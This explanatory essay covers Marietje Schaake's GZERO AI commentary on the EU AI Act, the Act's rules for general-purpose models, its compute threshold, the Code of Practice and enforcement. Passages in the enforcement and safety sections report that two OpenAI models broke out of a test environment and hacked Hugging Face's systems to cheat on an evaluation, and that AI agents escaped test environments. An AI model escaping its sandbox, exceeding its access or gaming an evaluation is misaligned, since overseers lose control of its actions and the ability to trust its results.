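# Marietje Schaake's GZERO AI commentary on the EU AI Act and technology regulation

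## The series, its host and the law under negotiation

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch former politician who works on technology policy at Stanford University. From October 2023 to May 2024 she presented short videos on artificial intelligence for GZERO AI, a newsletter and video series from the news company GZERO Media. In several of them she discussed the EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023 and which entered into force in August 2024. She wanted the law to cover foundation models, the large AI models that many different products are built on. She also argued that AI companies were making decisions that belong to public institutions. She warned about AI's effect on elections, including through deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or sound that pass for recordings of real people.

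Ian Bremmer founded GZERO Media in 2017. It is a subsidiary of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy he also founded. GZERO Media's *GZERO AI launches October 31st* announced a weekly newsletter with a data column by the technology writer Azeem Azhar and video columns by Schaake and Taylor Owen, a professor of public policy at McGill University in Canada. GZERO Media's *GZERO AI* describes the videos as covering topics from disinformation and regulation to economic and political effects. Owen opened the series on 30 October 2023, a day before the newsletter's launch, with an episode on AI in the war between Israel and Hamas.

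### Schaake's roles

Schaake sat in the European Parliament for a Dutch liberal party from 2009 to 2019, working on trade, foreign affairs and technology. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center credits her with initiating the EU's net neutrality law, which obliges internet providers to treat all traffic alike. GZERO Media's *Marietje Schaake* says only that she "helped to launch" the policy, and adds that she pressed for stricter export controls on surveillance technology and led an election observation mission to Kenya. When she left parliament, she became the first international policy director of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and the first international policy fellow of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, where her task was to help turn academic research into recommendations that governments could use.

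Before the AI series, Schaake presented a weekly GZERO series called "Cyber in 60 Seconds" as part of her job as a senior adviser to Eurasia Group. Its first episode dates from Facebook's dispute with the Australian government over news links, well before the release of ChatGPT. Even then, she argued in *EU & US* that the growing power of technology companies and "the privatization of governance" were eroding democracy. Her argument about AI companies therefore applies her older argument about technology companies to a new product. GZERO still described her as a Eurasia Group adviser in February 2022, in the caption to her *Constant Russian attacks on Ukraine in cyberspace* (2022). Its usual caption for GZERO AI mentions only her Stanford fellowship and her former seat in parliament.

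That caption omits that Schaake took part in some of the processes on which she commented. Five days before her first episode, the UN Secretary-General named her to a new advisory body on how the world should govern AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, including Bremmer, executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Carme Artigas, a Spanish secretary of state whose government was then negotiating the AI Act on behalf of the member states. Schaake told viewers about her appointment in December 2023, when she praised how quickly the UN was moving.

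Schaake held another post that she did not mention in her episode on the AI Act. In April 2023 she became a special adviser to Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, according to Table.Media's *Technology geopolitics* (2023). The Commission is the EU's executive and one of the three parties to the AI Act negotiations. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Marietje SCHAAKE* (2023), a participant profile dated 4 December 2023, still lists the position. The role overlapped with her commentary, but probably only slightly. Special advisers work about 25 days a year on average and must declare that they have no conflict of interest, according to the European Commission's *Role of special advisers*. Her brief was the geopolitics of technology, and on foundation models she defended an addition that the European Parliament had made to the Commission's draft.

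Although the British government invited Schaake to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, she called the event a "prestige project" that its organisers had put together in haste. In October 2024, in GZERO Media's *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, an interviewer asked her about the report of the UN body on which she sat. She replied that the EU and the US did not want global governance of AI, although she thought this was where the UN could contribute most. Her membership of the body is relevant to that view of the UN's role, but GZERO's introduction to the interview does not mention it. She later helped to draft the Code of Practice, the 2025 document that AI providers may sign to show how they meet some of their duties under the Act.

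### The 13 episodes

GZERO's pages show 13 episodes by Schaake. The dated list in GZERO Media's *GZERO AI Video* runs to 18 June 2024 and omits two of hers, from 19 April and 6 May, which appear elsewhere on the site. New videos came out almost every week until the end of February 2024 and about every two weeks after that. Owen presented the episodes on Taiwan's election and on the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal by OpenAI's board.

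| Date | Title | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 Oct 2023 | Rishi Sunak's first-ever UK AI Safety Summit: What to expect | Governments should hear more than chief executives, and discuss present harms as well as catastrophes. |
| 7 Nov 2023 | UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together | The summit gave present harms more room than critics had feared, but hardly touched on jobs. |
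| 21 Nov 2023 | Is the EU's landmark AI bill doomed? | The AI Act should cover foundation models, with the strictest duties for the most powerful companies. |
| 5 Dec 2023 | Singapore sets an example on AI governance | Governments should consult experts from many fields before they settle AI policy. |
| 20 Dec 2023 | AI in 2024: Will democracy be disrupted? | Governments are right not to leave AI to companies; job losses and elections need more attention. |
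| 16 Jan 2024 | Davos 2024: AI is having a moment at the World Economic Forum | Talk about AI's risks should lead to rules that somebody can enforce. |
| 1 Feb 2024 | Will Taylor Swift's AI deepfake problems prompt Congress to act? | Technology companies must do more against non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and Congress should legislate. |
| 16 Feb 2024 | AI & human rights: Bridging a huge divide | Human rights are an afterthought in AI policy, and governments should enforce the laws they have. |
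| 29 Feb 2024 | Gemini AI controversy highlights AI racial bias challenge | Google's failed attempt to correct bias casts doubt on leaving such choices to companies. |
| 20 Mar 2024 | Should we regulate generative AI with open or closed models? | There are many degrees between open and closed; independent review before release deserves study. |
| 3 Apr 2024 | OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear | Voice cloning already does harm, and every company should face the same independent scrutiny. |
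| 19 Apr 2024 | AI policy formation must include voices from the global South | Policy debates pay too little attention to people outside China, the US and Europe. |
| 6 May 2024 | AI and war: Governments must widen safety dialogue to include military use | Work on AI safety should include binding rules for military AI. |

Most episode transcripts are 250 to 600 words long, a few minutes of speech, so Schaake usually states a position and gives one or two reasons for it. She seldom examines objections in detail.

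Several of the early episodes are about whom governments should listen to on AI. Before the British summit, Schaake complained that governments relied too heavily on company bosses when they discussed AI, and asked them to include civil society groups, academics with differing views and people who could describe AI's effects in daily life. Afterwards she reported that she had met a wide variety of civil society representatives there, and that the programme had covered discrimination and threats to democracy as well as more distant dangers. A month later, *Singapore sets an example on AI governance* (Schaake, 2023) praised the Singaporean government for bringing together experts from several disciplines and countries and first asking them which questions to ask. She hoped other governments would copy this "listening mode", because so much was already happening that policy needed well-informed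 advice. Singapore was consulting her too, which gives her praise a little less weight. Consultation also doesn't commit a government to anything, and she plainly wanted commitments. From Davos in January, Schaake (2024) asked for firm guardrails and "enforceable action", and complained that people worried about civil liberties and people promising scientific breakthroughs were having entirely separate conversations.

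Schaake returns to two concerns, jobs and the Global South, without developing a detailed proposal for either. She noticed that jobs barely came up at the British summit until Elon Musk told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an interview afterwards that AI would eliminate a great many of them. In her review of the year, Schaake (2023) called job displacement potentially the "most devastating" development and regretted that AI had played no part in the Dutch election campaign. She said it might be time to talk about taxing AI companies, since somebody would have to pay to retrain workers, but she named no rate or tax base. Early in 2024 she told GZERO Media that upheaval at work could bring political unrest and more populism. GZERO set that warning beside an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide. That figure measures exposure to AI, which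 includes jobs that AI may make more productive, so it is not a forecast of job losses. In April 2024 Schaake argued that people in the Global South are missing from policy debates and that the harms they face can differ from those in rich countries. She mentioned the 2,000 or so languages of the African continent, the cheap labour in developing countries that goes into training language models, and disinformation that spreads by WhatsApp and in synthetic voices while experts elsewhere concentrate on text and video. She had said in December that AI will also affect people who are not yet online. Only one of the 13 episodes has the Global South as its subject.

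### How the AI Act works, and how the EU negotiated it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. A company's duties depended on what a system was for, and they grew with the harm that this use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse for a low score.
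- **High risk.** Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is an example. A company may sell it, but has to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make it possible for a person to oversee the system.
- **Limited risk.** A customer-service chatbot falls here, and its provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds no specific duties for a spam filter, or for most other everyday software.

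Under this scheme, the same technology can fall into different levels. A text generator carries almost no obligations when it drafts advertisements for a shop, but many when it ranks job applicants. In *Is the EU's landmark AI bill doomed?*, Schaake (2023) explained the reasoning with the examples of hiring, education and social benefits, where a decision can greatly affect a person's life and precautions should be proportionate. The design has survived with minor changes. The Act now prohibits nine practices, and eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, added the ninth, which prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

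Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, which raises the question of why a new law was needed. GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech* summarises a livestream on the risks of 2024 in which Schaake said people knew before AI that discrimination is illegal and that antitrust rules matter. She asked governments to enforce existing principles in new settings. The European Commission argues that older laws give some protection but not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected applicant may have a right to equal treatment but no way to show that a program violated it. On that view, the Act's record-keeping and oversight duties make the older rights usable, which broadly fits Schaake's position, since she wanted both new rules and enforcement of existing ones.

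The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve an EU law of this kind. The Commission writes the first draft, and Parliament and the Council each work out their own version. Small teams from both then meet in private negotiations called trilogues, where the Commission helps broker a compromise. Negotiators commonly work from a table with one column for each institution's text and a fourth for the wording they agree on. They tend to settle the easy articles early and leave the hard ones for the end, when they can trade concessions between them. The deal is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each voted for the final text.

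Schaake's two episodes on the Act come from the last weeks of this process. On 5 December 2023, just before the final planned round, she said the open issues were AI in national security, the extent of human rights protections, and foundation models. She said political consensus had seemed within reach until about a month earlier, and that an extra round would not surprise her. The negotiators reached a deal that same week.

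The member states kept much of their freedom on national security, because the Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Schaake's last episode deals with military AI but does not mention the Act. She said governments were setting up one AI safety body after another while paying almost no attention to AI in war. A system might mistake somebody for a legitimate drone target, she said, and companies were supplying facial recognition to the battlefield in Ukraine under few rules.

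The dispute over foundation models arose from the Act's original design. The Commission drafted its proposal before products such as ChatGPT reached the public, and the proposal classified AI by use. It had no obvious place for a model that can serve thousands of uses, so Parliament added rules for the models themselves. In November 2023 France and Germany were resisting those rules.

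## Whether the EU AI Act should regulate foundation models

Schaake thought that France and Germany were making a mistake. In her episode of 21 November 2023, she argued that developers build many products on each foundation model, so problems in the model "ripple through like an earthquake" into those products. For example, if a model rates job applicants lower when their CVs show a gap for childcare, every recruitment tool that relies on it may do the same, and each company that sells such a tool has to discover the problem separately.

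She then turned to who bears the compliance costs. A law that covers only how models are used puts the duties on the company that sells the recruitment tool. That company is often small, and it usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. She argued that anyone who wants to protect startups from liability and "very high compliance costs" should "start at the roots" and make sure the model is safe before others build on it.

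Schaake asked for tiered rules rather than strict rules for every model, with the closest scrutiny for "the most powerful players", and said that many other sectors already worked this way. She did not say what the duties would be or how to measure power. She also assumed that checking a model would save work for the companies building on it. It would save some, but the maker of a general model cannot foresee thousands of uses, and a recruitment company would still have to test its own tool on its own applicants. Rules for models might therefore add to the rules for uses without replacing any.

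Schaake explained the opposing concern more fully on 5 December than she had in November. The question was how to regulate foundation models without putting European companies at a disadvantage to their leading American competitors.

### The French, German and Italian alternative

Just before Schaake's November episode, the French, German and Italian governments set out their objections in a short position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They supported the Act but wanted it to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, because the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime.

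Under the governments' proposal, every developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it would make suspected violations public. There would be no fines at first, but if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, the EU could add sanctions after studying what had gone wrong.

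The three governments' proposal is closer to Schaake's position than the word "self-regulation" suggests, because both sides wanted some compulsory disclosure about the models. They disagreed about penalties and tiers. The governments rejected a "two-tier approach" without giving a reason in their paper. According to The Decoder, they objected because customers might trust smaller European providers less if the code bound only the major providers, most of them American.

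France and Germany each had a young developer to consider, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, competing with far richer American companies. Documentation and testing take a larger share of a small company's income than of Google's. Untried rules are also especially risky for a company that can't afford to redo its compliance work when regulators change their minds. These are serious objections to badly designed rules, but they are weaker against a scheme that puts its heaviest duties on the largest models, as Schaake had asked.

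The governments were right that much harm depends on how a model is used, but some harms don't involve a regulated product. Someone who steals a model or uses one to write malicious software isn't a company with compliance duties. Only the developer can do much to prevent those cases. Schaake did not make this argument in her episode, although it supports her conclusion at least as well as her point about startups does. It became the main reason for the stricter of the Act's two tiers.

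### The two tiers and the compute threshold

The final Act calls these models general-purpose AI models and divides them into two groups, against the wishes of the three governments. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes baseline requirements for all providers and a second tier of safety and security requirements for models with systemic risk.

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) sets out each group's obligations. All providers must document their models and give certain information to the authorities or to the companies that build on those models. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless their models carry systemic risk.

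Providers in the second tier must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. These risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of human control over a model. Providers must evaluate their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

A model falls into the second tier by presumption when its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. There is a simple way to estimate that number:

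training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To make a prediction, a model needs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above the threshold, by nearly four times |
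| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below it, at about 63 percent |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model in the table would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those.

Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it measures the computation used in training rather than the danger the model poses. Training methods improve, so a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations a year or two later. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill with little computation. Many models become more capable when they run for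 longer on a question, which happens after training. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people use a model, although a fault in a popular model does more harm.

The Act allows for some of this. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission can put a model that falls below the threshold into the second tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in that tier. The Commission can also change the threshold.

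Schaake had asked for the strongest measures for the most powerful players. The Act applies a slightly different test by ranking models rather than companies, so a small company with a huge model is placed in a higher tier than a very large company with a modest one. In practice, the two tests mostly cover the same companies because training a model above the threshold is expensive.

### The Code of Practice

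The Act's duties for models are binding but general, and it leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed such a code in its version of the law. The idea probably came from the three governments' paper. If so, the governments influenced how companies meet the binding duties they had opposed.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

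Schaake was one of the thirteen. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists her as chair of Working Group 4 and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair of Working Group 3. Her group dealt with providers' internal risk management and governance, meaning how a company organises itself to handle the risks of its models.

That subject is now mainly in the Code's Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes its three measures. A provider must:

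- define four responsibilities, namely risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and say who holds each of them
- give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power
- promote a healthy risk culture, so that they take a balanced approach to risk

The first measure needed the most clarification, according to the study, which appeared more than a year after the Code. It offers providers a detailed checklist. Such rules make it harder for a company to claim that nobody was in charge, but they can't establish whether the person in charge made a good decision.

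Schaake discussed her work on the Code in *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake*, a September 2025 episode of The AI Policy Podcast. She and her host talked about how the Code was drafted, the systemic risks that the Act addresses, and how the Code helps companies show that they comply. By then she had moved from commenting on the rules to helping write them, so her view of the Code is a participant's.

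Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, report that European industry also applied pressure, with 46 chief executives asking the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act a week before the Code was published. Caroli and Uuk attribute the Code's delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

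Most large Western developers signed the code anyway. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list.

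Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha both signed the Code, which is limited evidence against the fear that rules for models would be unbearable for European developers. Signing is the easier way to comply with duties that bind a company anyway, so it doesn't necessarily show approval. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, particularly if the rules delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

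### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the providers, could not enforce them for another year. That year somewhat resembled the observation period that the three governments had wanted. During it, many developers published only a cursory summary of their training data, and some published none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The summary is among the Act's simpler duties. This is fairly good evidence for Schaake's side, because it suggests that developers don't reliably disclose what they should when there is no penalty for failing to do so.

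Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's global turnover or €15 million, and notes that companies can also be fined for refusing a request for information. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

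The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the supervisors very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know from developers of the most advanced models:

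- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the advice they receive
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

These questions had become less theoretical since 2023. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The harm arose during the developer's own testing, before any downstream company had built a product, so a law that covered only the uses of AI would have given the EU little reason to question OpenAI about it.

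The Act also handled the case imperfectly. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the breach fell into a grey area, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories wanted the Commission to go beyond requesting information and, where necessary, to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they use,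 and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

That capacity is small. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. They supervise some of the richest companies in the world. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like. Schaake's case for putting duties on the strongest companies assumed a supervisor strong enough to enforce them, but she did not discuss this assumption in November 2023. It is too early to judge the AI Office, which in four months of enforcement has asked questions but issued no publicly reported fine.

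### The AI Omnibus and the cost to downstream firms

The part of the Act that the three governments preferred has had more setbacks than the part they opposed. The AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, six days before the first of the original deadlines. It did not delay the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

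One reason was a shortage of technical standards. Companies that follow an official European standard are presumed to comply with the law, which makes the rules far easier to apply. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. The three governments had warned against untested norms for models, but the same difficulty arose with the rules for uses of AI. Models still have no official standards. The Commission hasn't requested any and points providers to the Code, which doesn't carry the same presumption.

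Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the EU's changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real", because they postponed the burden without reducing it much. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, made a similar complaint before the postponement became law. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), it asked for a quick postponement and a separate, honest review of the Act's structural problems, with machinery makers, medical technology firms and developers of industrial software in mind.

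The rules for models have given downstream firms some help with the costs that worried Schaake. A company that builds on another firm's model is now entitled to information about that model, and since August 2026 it can report the provider to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. Both measures fit her argument that responsibility should start with the model. But a recruitment company will still owe the full set of high-risk duties for its own tool, because the Act added duties for the model's provider without removing any from the company that uses the model. There has been little progress on liability. Voss complained that the Commission had neglected the subject since the start of its term, and other members of Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act.

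The largest saving for these firms so far has come from the Omnibus, which is unrelated to model regulation. The Omnibus also means that Schaake's claim about costs can't be tested until the high-risk duties apply, from December 2027. A small company with a recruitment tool will then find out how much of the work the model provider's documents can save it.

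## Whether AI companies should decide what is safe to release

Schaake's support for rules on foundation models follows from her broader view about who should make decisions that affect the public. In October 2024, while discussing her new book, *The Tech Coup*, she told GZERO Media that private companies were making more and more of the key decisions that once belonged to public institutions with a democratic mandate and independent oversight. The book makes this case about the whole technology industry. Her examples included companies that influence government decisions in health care and border control, and cybersecurity firms that choose which attacks to disclose. She called this an erosion of democracy because it leaves governments with less insight into digital systems and less ability to govern them.

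The description fits a border agency that buys software to rank travellers by risk, because a company then takes over part of a job that officials used to do. It fits the release of AI models less well. Public bodies did not generally approve software before it went on sale, so OpenAI and Google have not taken that decision away from anybody. To cover releases, her argument also needs the premise that a model can now affect the public so much that a public body should have a say. Several of her episodes give reasons to think so.

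### Her doubts about in-house checks

In her review of 2023, Schaake asked whether companies were well placed to assess risks, decide when research should go on the market and design all the checks on themselves. She mentioned "the dramatic saga at OpenAI". A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

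The dispute is good evidence that an internal check can fail when it conflicts with the interests of staff and investors. It is weaker evidence about decisions to release products, because the directors never said publicly that they were trying to stop an unsafe one.

Schaake's February 2024 episode was about Google's Gemini. Google had tried to correct for bias in the model's pictures, and Gemini produced images of ethnically diverse Nazis. Schaake asked how much control engineers have over what their models produce, and how Google could have put this one on the market. She also doubted that companies should decide how a model represents people, and noted that some people think no model can represent everyone fairly. If they are right, someone has to choose between competing ideas of fairness, and technical skill doesn't especially qualify engineers to make that choice for everyone else.

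Three weeks later, Schaake described an alternative in *Should we regulate generative AI with open or closed models?*, which reported on a workshop in Princeton. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open model, while a closed model is available only through its maker's service. Supporters of open models say that outsiders can study them and find faults. Supporters of closed models reply that secrecy keeps the most advanced technology away from criminals and hostile states. Schaake thought the debate had become tribal and that there were many positions in between. She was more interested in an idea that participants had discussed, under which a government would require independent assessment of the most advanced models during research, before anyone decided whether they were safe enough to release.

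Her reason was that companies push out their latest models because they fear a competitor will be faster. A developer that chooses to test for three more months may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Although she did not say so, review before release also matters more for open models, because developers cannot recall parameters that others have already copied. Google, by contrast, was able to switch off Gemini's pictures of people within days.

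Schaake did not say who would carry out the assessment, what "safe enough" would mean or whether the assessors could refuse a release. In her April 2024 episode on OpenAI's voice-cloning tool, she again asked for independent assessment and wanted it to apply equally to cautious companies and to those that "want to race ahead".

### Her remedies

Schaake wanted governments to begin with the laws they already had. In a GZERO Media livestream, she said that discrimination was illegal before AI and that governments' responsibility for national security had not changed. Schaake (2024), in *AI & human rights*, argued that the seeds of change are often already in the law and that enforcement is too weak. She complained that AI specialists and human rights specialists "speak in parallel universes". This is also a practical obstacle, since a regulator can hardly prove that a model discriminates unless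 it employs someone who can test models.

Older laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. A court can compensate a job applicant whom a program rejected unlawfully, and a competition authority can fine a dominant company, but neither normally examines a model before its release. That is a good reason for her second remedy, binding rules written for AI. At the end of 2023 she distinguished the AI Act from the year's many voluntary codes and declarations, and also mentioned President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

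In the 2024 interview, Schaake also proposed using public procurement and investment. She wanted governments to remain just as accountable when they use technology or contractors for public tasks. She didn't specify conditions, but a hospital or border agency could, for instance, refuse to buy a system unless the contract let auditors inspect it and required the supplier to keep records of the system's decisions. A government could set similar conditions when it invests in a company. These methods suit cases where companies do government work, and governments can start using them without new legislation. They have little effect on a company that releases a chatbot to the public and doesn't need the government as a customer.

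### The case for leaving the decision to companies

The people who built a model know how they trained it, can test versions that nobody else has seen and can often fix the problems they find. A public body starts with less information and usually pays its staff less. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the thinly staffed AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget.

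Schaake did not answer this objection directly in the series. Her Gemini episode partly answers it, because Google had plenty of expertise and still released a faulty product, though an outside assessor might have missed the fault too. A better reply is that measuring a risk and deciding how much of it the public should bear are separate tasks. For example, drug companies run clinical trials and regulators judge the results. Schaake compared technology to medicine in the interview, but only to say that it can be very valuable if people use it deliberately.

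If legislators write rules early, the rules may suit that year's technology and hold back better versions, and people who would have benefited from a product lose something while they wait for it. This worry has influenced policy. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed signing an order on vetting AI models in May 2026 because he feared it could dull America's technological edge. When GZERO Media asked Schaake whether the industry's version of this argument had any truth to it, she answered that "regulation" can have endless different outcomes, and that sustainability goals had encouraged electric cars. She added that lawmakers must also protect fundamental rights and national security, so innovation "may have to suffer a little bit". But she also writes, in a passage from her book that Duran reproduces in *The 'Tech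 Coup' with Marietje Schaake*, that the technology cannot and should not be stopped.

The comparison with electric cars is imperfect because an emissions target sets a goal and lets carmakers work out how to meet it, whereas a review before release may simply make a company wait. Schaake's other point is more persuasive because she admits a downside. She did not estimate its size, though, and "a little bit" could be an understatement if a review takes months in a field where models improve that fast.

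Strict rules can also protect the companies that already dominate a market. OpenAI can afford a long assessment more easily than a new rival can. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" that a model must pass before release. The request may be sincere and still benefit OpenAI commercially. Schaake's answer on innovation did not cover this problem. The stricter duties she wants for the most powerful companies would reduce it, and so would enforcing competition law. But the level playing field she calls for could make it worse, because a new rival would then face the same review as OpenAI.

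Schaake did not answer the free speech objection in these episodes. Language models write about history, religion and elections. If officials can hold back a model because of what it is likely to write, they can use that power against opinions they dislike, and a developer that needs their approval has a reason to train its model to please them. The Gemini case is awkward for Schaake because the pictures were absurd, but historical inaccuracy is not generally illegal, and many of the critics who laughed at Google would worry about a ministry deciding how AI should depict people.

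Her preference for existing law suggests a narrower answer. An authority can check whether a recruitment tool ranks equally qualified men and women differently, or whether a model helps people build a weapon, without judging anyone's opinions. That position seems more defensible, but it would leave Google to deal with most of what went wrong with Gemini.

### What counts as safety

Schaake also thought governments defined AI safety too narrowly. Before the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, she named environmental damage, market concentration and convincing synthetic media among the present harms that deserved attention. She thought the British government wanted to avoid regulation and, after Brexit, needed to attract AI companies. Critics feared the organisers had listened too much to people concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

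The programme reassured Schaake on that point, but she reported few concrete results. Britain and the United States each announced their own AI safety institute, and she wondered why they did not work together. Otherwise the summit mostly produced a statement about studying the risks further. She also asked how anyone could govern AI when companies had so much power and disclosed so little.

Her complaint still applies to much official testing. The American centre that tests models before release concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). One reason is that a tester can find out in advance whether a model is good at breaking into computers, while its effect on jobs depends on what thousands of employers do later. AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, which also counts somewhat against Schaake's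 emphasis. These escapes were examples of lost human control, a central concern of the people whose influence on the summit had worried the critics.

In a May 2024 GZERO Media episode, she made the same complaint about war. She said governments should add binding rules on military AI to their work on safety, because the harm from "overreliance on AI" was already visible while investors poured money into defence technology. She argued that the confusion of war let companies "jump into the void", and she wanted democratic countries to initiate rules that would uphold international humanitarian law. The AI Act does not provide such rules because it exempts purely military systems.

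The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, made her concern more concrete. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The strike is therefore a plausible but so far unproven example of what Schaake feared.

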